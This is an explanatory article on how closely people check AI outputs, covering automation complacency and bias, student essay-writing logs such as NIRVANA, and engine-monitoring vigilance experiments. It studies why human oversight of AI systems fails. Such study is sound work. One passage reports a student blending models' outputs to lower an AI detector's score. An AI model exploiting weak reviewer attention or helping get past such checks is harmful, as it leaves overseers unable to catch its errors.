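# How closely people check AI outputs: shallow review, automation complacency and how to measure them

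## What checking an AI output involves and how it can fail

In human review of AI outputs, a person reads what an AI system produces, such as a proposed action, a piece of code, a letter or an answer, and accepts, changes or rejects it before it is used. Anyone in this position is a *reviewer*, including a caseworker with a legal duty to check and a chatbot user who asked for the letter. Psychologists have studied much the same arrangement in people who supervise automatic controls since at least the early 1980s, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

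Law and company practice both rely on the person checking the output. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (consolidated text, European Commission website), providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. A July 2026 amendment delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Chatbot companies tell users that the system can make mistakes and that they should check what matters. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain that the products provide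 almost no means of doing this.

Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to providing a test. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines "meaningful" human oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. By that definition, oversight is meaningful only if the decisions are better than they would have been without the overseer, which a signature under every decision doesn't show.

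### Four kinds of review

One kind of review is deciding whether to approve an agent's next step. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and many agents pause before a step until the user allows it. Suppose the prompt shows the command "python3 setup.py". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving this command, which looks like routine installation, authorizes any code inside the script. The prompt shows none of that code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that an action may not contain the information a reviewer needs to judge it. For example, sending a spreadsheet to a supplier could be harmless or a leak, depending on what an earlier step copied into it. Some platforms let the reviewer do more than approve or reject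 an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can change the action's details or add context before anything runs.

A developer who reviews a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project, checks finished work before it joins the main code. For example, an agent told to add discount codes to a web shop changes six files and opens a pull request. A developer reads the changed lines, sees that the automatic tests pass, perhaps tries a discount code or two in the shop, and merges the change. The developer usually has more time than at an approval prompt, and much more to read.

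Editing an AI draft before sending it is the most familiar case, and it may be the easiest to mistake for a check. An employee of a letting agency asks a chatbot to answer a tenant who wants a deposit back. The draft is courteous and promises the money within 30 days, where the contract says 14. The employee softens the opening, cuts a sentence and sends it. There was real effort here, and all of it went into the wording. (Some students who hand in chatbot text as their own essays do not go even that far.)

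Rating answers for training is less visible to outsiders. Companies commonly train language models with human feedback. A rater might read two answers to a question about the safe dose of a painkiller and mark the better one, and training then pushes the model toward answers like the marked one. If the rater prefers a fluent answer with the wrong dose, the mistake doesn't immediately reach a patient, but the model learns from it. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible loop in which worn-down reviewers supply the judgements that shape later systems, but they do not measure it.

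### The steps of a check

The work a reviewer would have to do to catch an error is easiest to see when the error is already known. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers small Python tasks to complete with a coding agent and put faults into some of the agent's code. Some were *silent defects*, errors that pass the automatic checks and give no visible sign. In one task, the agent had to turn a club member's charges into a running total, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and it passed the checks.

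The reviewer first has to see that a check is needed. The green result can make one seem unnecessary, even though the instructions had explained that the checks behind it covered only basic functionality. The reviewer then has to look at the right thing, which here is how the code handles refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code doesn't target any specific problem.

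Then the reviewer must produce evidence that could expose the error. A test with a cancelled charge is relevant to the task but would not expose it, because correct code and faulty code give the same total. A test with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would expose the error, because correct code returns zero and the faulty code returns 50. Reading the line that handles refunds would also work. The reviewer must still recognise that 50 is the wrong answer. Some of the participants reached an output that exposed a defect but did not see what it meant. Last, the reviewer must correct the refund logic and run the test again.

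Each step depends on the one before, so the check fails if any step fails. Someone who succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given success at the one before, completes all five about 59% of the time. The step most likely to fail also differs between kinds of review. The letting agent could have checked the 14-day figure by opening the contract, but it never occurred to them to look at the number. The person facing "python3 setup.py" may be suspicious enough but have no evidence unless they leave the prompt to read the script.

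### Names for the failures

*Shallow engagement*, the broadest term, means accepting an AI output with little reading, testing or editing. It describes the behaviour without specifying a cause. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have narrower terms for its possible causes.

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes justify, so that failures go unnoticed. *Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. *Out-of-the-loop performance* is being less able to notice and fix a failure because one hasn't done the work oneself.

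Suppose the club from the programming task now uses an AI system to prepare its monthly statements, and three treasurers in turn approve the same wrong statement or fail to find its error. Anna has seen months of correct statements and opens only one in fifty, although the sums are large and the system is known to make mistakes. She never opens the wrong one, which is an example of complacency. Ben shows automation bias when he opens the statement but approves it because the system has attached a note that the balance is correct, although the bank record showing the refund is one click away. Carla opens both the statement and the bank record and suspects an error, but she gives up after half an hour. She has an out-of-the-loop failure because she has not worked out a balance since the system took over and no longer remembers how the club books refunds. More frequent checking would have helped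 Anna but not Carla.

Complacency and automation bias are rarely easy to separate in real cases. An approval two seconds after the statement appeared, for example, could be either. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. People can become complacent through *habituation*, in which their response to something weakens as they meet it repeatedly without consequence. At approval prompts, the result is usually called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified it as a core vulnerability.

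Another pair of terms sorts mistakes by their outcome. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on studies that included flight-simulator experiments, defines an *omission error* as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A *commission error* is following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite contrary signs. If the club's system flags doubtful statements but misses a bad one, and the treasurer therefore does nothing, that is an omission error. If the system recommends a late fee and the treasurer charges it to a member whose payment is on record, that is a commission error. The distinction suits a cockpit aid that issues discrete alerts and instructions. It fits AI-written work less well, because a developer who merges the faulty refund code has both relied on the checks raising no warning and followed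 what amounts to a recommendation.

*Reliability* is the share of cases the system handles correctly, the *detection rate* is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches, and an *escaped error* is one that the system makes and the reviewer misses. With N outputs, reliability r and detection rate d, the number of escaped errors is N × (1 − r) × (1 − d). For example, a thousand statements at 98% reliability contain 20 errors, and a treasurer with a detection rate of 60% catches 12 and misses 8. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate, so the detection rate means little without the number of good outputs rejected. Calculating the detection rate also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so researchers often use *planted errors*, known mistakes that they put into the review queue themselves.

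### Present, active, and able to catch an error

The easiest way to satisfy rules about human oversight is to have a person present, but the EDPS describes two cases where working conditions hindered proper review. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded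 volume.

Activity is a better sign of checking than presence, and an *interaction log*, a time-stamped record of what someone did on screen, can capture it. But it is still weak evidence that the person examined the output. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one remarked that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if it consisted of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked. Conversely, a person who sits still for a minute may be reading closely. The researchers therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how careful and confident the reviewer feels), behavioural oversight (the visible acts of looking for evidence) and effective oversight (finding and repairing the fault).

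Whether someone can catch an error depends partly on their situation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, the person can change the outcome, can obtain and understand the relevant information, controls their own actions, and wants to do what the role requires. The Polish advisers lacked sufficient causal power. On the EDPS's reading, the Robodebt staff had the power and the understanding in theory, but management's targets had distorted their intentions. These conditions help explain why a review role exists only in name. They are less helpful for the programmer in the refunds example, who meant well and could read the code, change it and run any test, but might still never think of the one test that mattered.

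### Careless acceptance and sensible economy

Quick approval is sometimes appropriate. Complacency means checking less than the error rate and the stakes call for, and sometimes they call for very little. A check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error escapes, and c is the time or money the check takes. Suppose an AI summary of a meeting has a 2% chance of containing a mistake, a read-through would find half of such mistakes, and a missed mistake causes ten minutes of confusion. Reading the summary then saves six seconds on average, so a three-minute check isn't worthwhile. If the output is a payment order with the same odds, and a missed mistake takes two working days to repair, the same three-minute check saves nearly ten minutes on average.

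People do seem to reason somewhat like this. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed users who checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, most of whom said they look harder at an agent's requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Checking less is sometimes deliberate. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees called it a matter of discipline, not awareness, but another said that when really busy they might not even realise they were doing it.

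The weak point in the reasoning is p, which reviewers mostly estimate from the failures they have seen, and these do not include silent defects. "Once I know it is doing a good job", one interviewee explained, the work can be handed over. That is sound only if a bad job would have been noticeable. The person who skips a check may also not be the one harmed by an error. In Robodebt, checking made employees miss targets, while the losses from not checking fell on claimants. Skipping the review could therefore make sense for an employee and still leave a claimant with a debt they did not owe.

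## Accepting text without working on it: what logs of student writing show

Robodebt staff could meet their targets by passing on what the system had produced. Students who write essays with a chatbot can similarly hand in what it produces. In *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) recorded what 77 college students in the United States did when they had this option.

The students wrote in an online editor with a built-in version of ChatGPT. The software logged every keystroke, deletion, copy and paste, along with every message to the chatbot and every answer, so the researchers could replay each session. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and had no instructions to act as a tutor or a writing aid. The researchers adapted the task from the ACT, a US college admissions test. The task described machines taking over human work and offered three opinions about it,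 one gloomy, one utilitarian and one hopeful. Students had to state their own position and relate it to at least one of these.

Students could use the chatbot or ignore it. The instructions suggested spending about 30 minutes and treating the essay as a graded class assignment, but nobody graded it. Each participant had a one-in-five chance of winning a $10 gift card, whatever they handed in. The median student spent about 21 minutes, wrote 344 words and sent the chatbot two messages.

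### Two ways to count a student's share

Jelson and colleagues calculated two ratios from four word counts. HA is the number of words the student typed, and HD is how many of those the student later deleted. GP is the number of words the student pasted from the chatbot, and GD is how many of those the student later deleted. The *Human Contribution Ratio* (HCR) is the student's share of the words in the finished essay:

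HCR = (HA − HD) / ((HA − HD) + (GP − GD))

The *Human Edit Ratio* (HER) is the student's share of all the adding and deleting that went on along the way:

HER = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

The HCR and HER both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a student pastes a 400-word answer, deletes 20 of its words and types 30 new ones. The student typed 30 of the finished essay's 410 words, so the HCR is 30/410, or about 0.07. The pasting, typing and deleting add up to 450 words, of which the student typed or deleted 50, so the HER is 50/450, or about 0.11.

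The HER is included because the HCR depends only on the final text. If a student types a 400-word draft, asks the chatbot to improve it, and replaces the whole draft with a 400-word rewrite, the HCR is 0, the same as for a student who pasted in an essay at the start and stopped. The HER is 800/1,200, or 0.67, because it counts both the 400 words the student typed and the 400 they deleted.

A student can also score 0.33 on the HER without typing a word, by pasting a 400-word answer, deleting all of it and pasting another. Jelson and colleagues count deletions as human work because they reflect a decision about what to keep. That is reasonable, but a student can make that decision without reading much. A person who reads a pasted text closely, finds nothing wrong and leaves it alone scores 0 on both ratios, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply them to reviewers. Jelson and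 colleagues describe the HER as an approximation of visible editing effort, which leaves out the effort of understanding a text or deciding whether to use it.

### Four groups of writers

The researchers plotted each student by the two ratios, then sorted the students into four groups with a clustering method, which puts nearby points together.

| Group | Students | Mean HCR | Mean HER | Typical session |
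|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Wrote the essay, with the chatbot as a source of ideas or not at all |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 | Mixed their own text with pasted text |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 | Wrote a draft, then replaced it with the chatbot's version |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Pasted an essay and changed almost nothing |

The name "Vibe Writers" comes from "vibe coding", in which a programmer has an AI system produce the code and types none of it. The 14 Vibe Writers are the clearest case of shallow engagement here, at least judging by their work in the editor. They finished significantly faster than each of the other three groups. They also felt less ownership of their essays than the Lead Authors did, which suggests that they knew how little of the work was theirs, so their shallow engagement looks more like a choice than a lapse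 of attention.

A companion paper, *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (Jelson, Manesh and colleagues, 2026), reports what the same 77 students asked for. Twenty asked for a complete essay outright, usually by pasting in the assignment with little or nothing of their own. Six never used the chatbot. Fifteen essays consisted entirely of ChatGPT's text. There were only 14 Vibe Writers, so at least one of those essays came from another group, presumably from a Drafter who had thrown out a whole draft.

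Lack of confidence doesn't seem to explain why students asked ChatGPT to write all or much of an essay, since confidence did not predict how often they did so. Students less confident in their writing sent more messages overall, but the extra ones asked for help with wording or revision. Students who rated ChatGPT as more useful did ask it to write all or much of the essay more often. Jelson and colleagues suggest motivation or time pressure as the likelier cause of these requests, though they measured neither.

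### What the replays add

Two of the researchers, who both teach writing-intensive courses, watched replays of selected sessions. The ratios describe one student's session well. The student, labelled P77, copied most of the assignment into the chatbot, got an essay, asked for a version that included a short "personal view", and pasted the result without further edits. A graph of the essay's length over time stays flat, then jumps once at the end. P77's one intellectual contribution was telling the chatbot to argue that progress is generally good but that people should be wary of relying on machines too much. The ratios can't show whether P77 read the essay before pasting it.

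P26 is harder to classify. The clustering put this student among the Collaborators, who wrote about half of their essays' words themselves on average. In the replay, the instructors saw the student have the chatbot write the first draft and then adjust it in small steps to suit their own style. P26 also adopted the opinion the chatbot had chosen from the three in the assignment, although the instructors allow that the student may have agreed with it. Both ratios count rewording as writing, so someone who rephrases half the sentences and questions none of the claims can score the same as someone who wrote half the essay. The letting agent who softened a letter's opening but left the wrong deadline in place would also get some credit.

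The instructors may have judged P26 a little too harshly. The companion paper quotes a message in which P26 told the chatbot that "my original paragraph had more of a human touch" and asked it to restore that quality. So P26 had compared two versions of at least one paragraph and preferred the tone of the original.

Neither ratio measures this kind of work, because it takes place in the chat window. The companion paper describes a student, P74, whose 641-word essay was 87.1% ChatGPT text, which would give an HCR of about 0.13. But P74 sent 11 messages, some of which made substantive criticisms. One complained that the draft only surveyed other people's perspectives, and gave ChatGPT several sentences to build on. Another objected that the conclusion was "a bit too whimsical". P74 read the output, found faults and had them corrected, as a good reviewer would.

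High scores can also be misleading. P57 began with almost the same request for a complete essay as P77, but used the result only as a reference and wrote a different essay. P47 took ideas from the chatbot's answer and wrote the essay alone. Both count as Lead Authors, which is correct as a description of who wrote the sentences. But if either had retyped a false claim from the chatbot, the log would have recorded it as the student's own words.

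### How common is it?

The logs show that 26 students, about a third, kept no chatbot text in their essays. Another third, the Drafters and Vibe Writers, submitted essays that were almost entirely ChatGPT's; the Vibe Writers alone were 18% of the sample. Jelson and colleagues say that most students submitted essays composed largely of their own text, but the 37 Lead Authors were only 48% of the sample, so this is true only if some of the Collaborators count as well.

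That 18% is probably specific to the study's conditions. The advertisement described the project as a study of essay writing and ChatGPT, the chatbot's tab was in plain view, and no reward depended on doing the task well. Jelson and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may have encouraged pasting. They add that real students are also sometimes bored or short of time.

Students in a very different setting took much less from the chatbot. In *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) studied six sections of introductory writing courses at Boston University. The instructors gave students ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, taught them ways to use it and to question its answers, and allowed up to half of any major assignment to be AI-generated. Students had to put AI-generated text in blue. In the papers of the 50 students who agreed to take part,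 8.2% of the words were blue. Of these students, 26 used no blue text at all, and the share among the other 24 was 13.2%. In 18.6% of the 290 prompts in the chat logs they shared, students asked ChatGPT to write something. They more often asked for revisions or explanations.

The students showed this restraint in real courses with real grades, which makes it more impressive than the same result in an online study. But the 8.2% depends on students' honesty, and students didn't have to use blue where ChatGPT had helped revise their own sentences, which was the most common request in the chat logs. The 50 participants were volunteers from a total of 89, and they had enrolled knowing that the course would involve experiments with AI. The instructors also met students individually to discuss their drafts. Madsen Hardy and colleagues credit the teaching, and they may be right, but the study had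 no comparison group that was given the same permission to use ChatGPT without the lessons.

A small experiment suggests that access to a chatbot isn't enough to make people skip the work. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, randomly assigned 24 students to write a short essay with no chatbot, with a chatbot limited to three prompts and short answers, or with unlimited access. Six of the eight students with unlimited access still began by writing on their own. The unlimited group also took the longest, averaging 30.4 minutes against 22.5 for the group with no chatbot. With eight students in each group, the averages could easily shift in a repeat. The students also wrote in person at a session the researchers ran, which may have discouraged them from pasting in an essay and leaving early.

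Students using newer models on their own coursework seem less restrained about copying. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, asked 16 computer science students to bring in recent chat logs, from models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and explain what they had done with each answer. For written work such as lab reports and literature reviews, most of those who discussed it copied the generated text and made minor edits. Three first used an outline to guide the text, so that they would have less to fix afterwards. The edits included cutting overlong passages, matching the text to the actual experiment, and correcting invented data or citations, so some of them fixed real errors.

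The students made these edits because a paper that ignored the requirements, or that an AI detector flagged, could get a low grade. One student combined the answers of several models, partly to get better sentences and partly to lower the detection score. Effort on quizzes also varied with the stakes. Four of the five students who had used a chatbot to solve quizzes admitted that near a deadline they copied the answers and never looked at them again. With more time, all five preferred to understand the solution, partly because they would later take exams without a chatbot. One said that unless a quiz was linked to an exam, "I just copy the answer".

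*Tracking Editorial Footprints* (2025) tested whether the effort people put into writing with AI depends on the situation. 15 undergraduates each did two writing tasks with ChatGPT, one with instructions to be quick and make minimal effort and the other with instructions to be thorough. The final texts were about equally long, but the students made significantly more edits and used a wider range of prompts when they were trying to be thorough. It isn't surprising that people work harder when they are told to and are being recorded, but the result is still a reason to treat "Vibe Writer" as a description of one session rather than a type of person.

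### Less time on text with an AI label

People might also revise a text less carefully if they believe AI wrote it. In *Generative AI in academic writing*, Radtke and Rummel (2024) asked 303 learners to revise two texts, one labelled as written by a peer and the other as written by AI. The learners spent less time on the text labelled as AI-written, but the label made no difference to how many places they marked for improvement or how many revisions they made. Those who trusted AI more, or who tended toward what the researchers call "loafing" in AI-assisted writing, spent less time on the AI-labelled text. Learners with more experience of academic writing found more to improve and revised more extensively, whichever label the text had.

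The shorter time is therefore weak evidence of poorer checking. The learners may have skimmed, or they may have worked faster and checked just as well. The number of changes can't settle this, because two people can each make ten changes while only one corrects the false sentence. *How Learners Detect Revision Occasions in Texts Labeled as Peer-Written or AI-Generated* reports a follow-up with 152 learners, in which Radtke, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used an identical text under both labels. Learners found slightly fewer surface problems under the AI label, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there was no notable difference for problems of meaning.

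More experienced editors seem to edit differently when they are told that AI wrote the text. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared edits to scientific abstracts written by people and by AI, with and without a label giving the source. Among editors with at least a master's degree, disclosing that an abstract was AI-written cut the share of restructuring by about 16 percentage points and raised the share of word substitution by about 19. Disclosing a human author had the opposite effect. Editors with less education treated the two kinds of abstract more alike. The paper's explanation for the shift is a stigma against AI text. Replacing words is a shallower revision than reorganising an argument, although it can correct a serious error, such as "increased" where the result was a decrease.

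A related trial, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), concluded that beliefs about AI authorship drove much of the editing, more than the objective quality of the abstracts did. Radtke and Rummel, however, found that the label had no effect on the number of revisions. The participants and tasks were different, and the label may matter more to people with firm habits of scientific writing. It may also affect motivation a little. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people who believed that AI had done the creative part found the task slightly less meaningful and were 3.4 percentage points less likely to contribute a slogan of their own (26% of participants contributed one).

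### Are students a fair comparison for reviewers?

The Vibe Writer can reasonably be compared to the reviewer who approves everything, because both start with a fluent text that already looks finished. In NIRVANA, the groups that used more chatbot text scored higher than the Lead Authors on a standard scale of sentence length and word difficulty, so an essay could look accomplished with no effort from the student. Both people can also skip the work, since the student can still upload the essay and the reviewer can still send the letter.

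Both also get little feedback on mistakes, though feedback can make a difference. Among Lin and colleagues' students, six of the nine who used a chatbot for programming projects copied the code, ran it, gave the chatbot any error message and repeated this until the program worked. They read little and mostly didn't care how the code worked, but a crash forced them to deal with the problem. Mistakes in an essay don't cause a crash, and nor do silent defects in code, such as the one that made the club program ignore refunds.

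The NIRVANA study may be weak evidence of how well people check AI output, because the students were asked to write an essay, not to find errors. Handing in an unread essay is a failure to write, which is a separate problem from failing to check. An opinion piece about automation also contains few claims that could be plainly wrong, and the researchers didn't assess the essays' quality or count their mistakes, so we can't use the study to calculate what share of errors the students caught.

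The stakes were also close to zero. The participants' chances in the raffle didn't depend on the quality of their essays, so a missed error had almost no consequences for them and even a quick check was hardly worth the time. By that standard, the Vibe Writers were not complacent. They may simply not have cared about the essay, which is reasonable when nobody will grade it. A developer who has to repair the web shop when the discount codes fail has more reason to check.

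The students could also avoid reviewing altogether, whereas a caseworker or a developer gets the finished output whether they want it or not. Students who wanted to do the work properly could write the essay themselves, and about half of all the students did. It is hard to say how the Lead Authors would have behaved if they had been handed 400 words of fluent text and told to approve or correct it. Some would have read every line, and others would probably have found it harder to take an interest in a text they had not written. The 18% who pasted and left therefore can't serve as an estimate for reviewers, for whom the true figure could be higher or lower.

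A narrower finding does carry over to other reviewers. People can accept an output almost untouched the first time they see it, if the text looks finished and they have little to lose. Each session was short and separate, so the Vibe Writers' behaviour can't have come from months of watching the system get things right, as Anna had with the club's statements (though some students had surely used ChatGPT before). The closest match is with reviewers who also see finished-looking outputs and have little to lose, such as the Robodebt staff, or a rater who compares two answers about a painkiller and will never meet the patient.

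The students in Lin and colleagues' study did have something to lose, so their behaviour suggests how a reviewer with more at stake might act. They corrected what a marker was likely to penalise, and one of them worked to get past an AI detector. Sixteen students are a weak basis for predicting what caseworkers and developers will do. But if reviewers behave like these students, they will look first for errors they could be blamed for and pay the least attention to errors that nobody is likely to trace back to them.

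## Why people stop watching reliable automation

The obvious explanation for why Anna, the treasurer, opens only one statement in fifty is that she stopped looking because the system had a good record. Aviation psychologists had this explanation long before anyone tested it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) recounts that a 1976 NASA manual for coding incident reports defined complacency as self-satisfaction based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". For years afterwards, people mostly used the word to classify incidents that had already happened.

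### An engine monitor that sometimes failed

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and three colleagues at the Catholic University of America ran the experiment that most later work builds on. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the experiment, and the 1992 report describes the set-up in detail.

Twenty-four adults used a desktop flight simulation with three tasks on the screen at once. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges, which a computer also monitored. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer moved away from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a malfunction,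 the green "OK" light stayed on, much as tests still pass when they miss a defect in code. The person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. They also told participants to focus on the other two tasks because the gauges were now automated.

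People caught 82% of the computer's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. The computer missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block in both conditions, so people also missed about three per block when reliability was constant and fewer than one when it varied. The two groups had been about equally good at watching the gauges by hand. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management during the experiment, so the group with variable reliability did not catch more failures by neglecting its other work.

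Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this difference from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and each further encounter of the same kind reinforces that view. They can therefore settle on an opinion of a computer that behaves the same way in every block, but not of one that keeps changing.

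In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose computer missed seven of sixteen malfunctions watched it no better than people whose computer missed two. The consistency of the automation affected how well they watched it, but its level of reliability did not, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. *Effects of Automation Reliability and Failure Rate on Monitoring Performance in a Multi-Task Environment* (May, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993), however, found that people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they monitored by hand. The level of reliability probably matters too, but people can neglect a system that fails often if it fails at a steady rate.

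The timing also fits poorly with the usual account, in which a good record slowly lulls people until they stop watching. The constant group's detection rate was low from early on and stayed low, while the variable group's climbed above 80% after the fourth block. The gap between the groups was not yet statistically significant in the first ten minutes, and it grew mainly because the variable group learned to watch. Many participants in the constant group seem hardly to have started watching once the computer took over the gauges.

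For the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting malfunctions. The constant group then caught more of them than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

Real autopilots fail much less often than a computer that misses two malfunctions every ten minutes, so in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a session. People who also had other tasks were worse at detecting the failure than people who only had to monitor, and people were more likely to miss a failure late in the session than an early one. Reviewing a good AI system is closer to watching for a single failure, but this design yields only one hit or miss per person, so the estimates are imprecise.

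### Attention that goes to other work

In the 1993 article's second experiment, 16 more people did nothing but monitor the gauges. They detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. So people could see a drifting pointer, and consistent reliability alone did not stop them from checking, but people neglected the gauges when they also had other tasks to do.

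In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded from the experiments up to 2010 that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In the joystick task, the target drifts off centre as soon as the person ignores it, so they have to attend to it constantly. They can usually ignore the gauges without consequence because the computer deals with them. People therefore attend to the joystick task first and give the gauges whatever attention is left. On this account, the person is working hard throughout, so calling them lazy or inattentive can be misleading.

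According to the same review, neither expertise nor simple practice prevents the problem. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. They performed better with the aid as long as it worked, but when it missed a particular conflict, they were worse at detecting it than when they had worked without the aid. Practice probably doesn't help much because controllers who practise with a system that is nearly always right mostly learn that they don't need to check it.

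A learning process could produce the same pattern without any attitude such as self-satisfaction. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model made of simple connected units that reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability and the effect of task complexity. The model also reproduced the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time, one of the proposed remedies. This fit doesn't prove that people work the same way, but it suggests that the moral overtones of the word "complacency" are unnecessary.

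One result of the founding experiment is hard to explain with the attentional account. If people in the constant group had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel, they should have tracked better or managed the fuel better than the variable group, but they did neither. The extra attention may have been more than those tasks could use. Or some of it may not have gone to any task, which would fit a rival theory. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that people's attentional capacity shrinks when they have too little to do, leaving them with less attention to give when a failure comes. But that theory doesn't easily explain why the 16 people who had only the gauges to watch, and so had the lightest workload, detected almost every failure.

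Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had looked for complacency in an earlier study, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, and mostly did not find it. They had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours and report when two of the 16 aircraft were at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these pairs but missed two, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and one near the end. With 20 students in each group, each group had 40 chances to detect those two pairs. The aided students detected 35 and the unaided students detected 36.

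The aid announced 22 of the 24 pairs in the session (about 92%), so it was roughly as reliable as the better engine monitor. But the students had no joystick or fuel pumps to attend to. Their only other job was to spot aircraft whose altitude had been replaced by three Xs, which meant scanning the same numbers that would reveal a missed pair. The experimenters also told them that backing up the aid was an important part of the task, whereas participants in the engine experiment were told to focus elsewhere. If the attentional account is right, complacency should be weak under these conditions.

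The students also had 90 seconds to notice a pair, compared with ten in the gauge task. At first, the aid slowed them down. Aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to find the first pair the aid missed, while unaided students took 14.1. With a ten-second limit, many of those slow detections would have counted as misses. By the end of the session the difference was no longer significant, with averages of 26.0 seconds for aided students and 23.9 for unaided students. The gap closed because the unaided students had become slower, while the aided students had hardly changed.

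### Worse as the watch goes on

People who watch for infrequent signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, with or without automation. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth studied it for the British armed forces during the Second World War, because radar operators were missing submarines towards the end of their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Occasionally it took a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The rate rose only slightly over the remaining hour of the two-hour test.

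How much people slow down over time depends on what they have to look for. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, the unaided students took an average of 19.8 seconds to find a same-altitude pair in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. The time they needed to notice the three Xs didn't change, and nobody missed any. The Xs are visible at a glance, but finding a same-altitude pair requires reading and comparing two numbers. If reviewers are similar, someone who has spent the afternoon reading AI-written letters will still notice a missing paragraph, but will be more likely to miss the letting agency's 30 days, which are wrong only in comparison with the contract.

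Researchers disagree about what exactly changes when people detect fewer signals. Signal detection theory distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell a signal from its absence, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Detections can fall because sensitivity drops or because the criterion rises. A tired reviewer may no longer see the difference between a sound statement and a faulty one, or may see it but need to feel surer before objecting.

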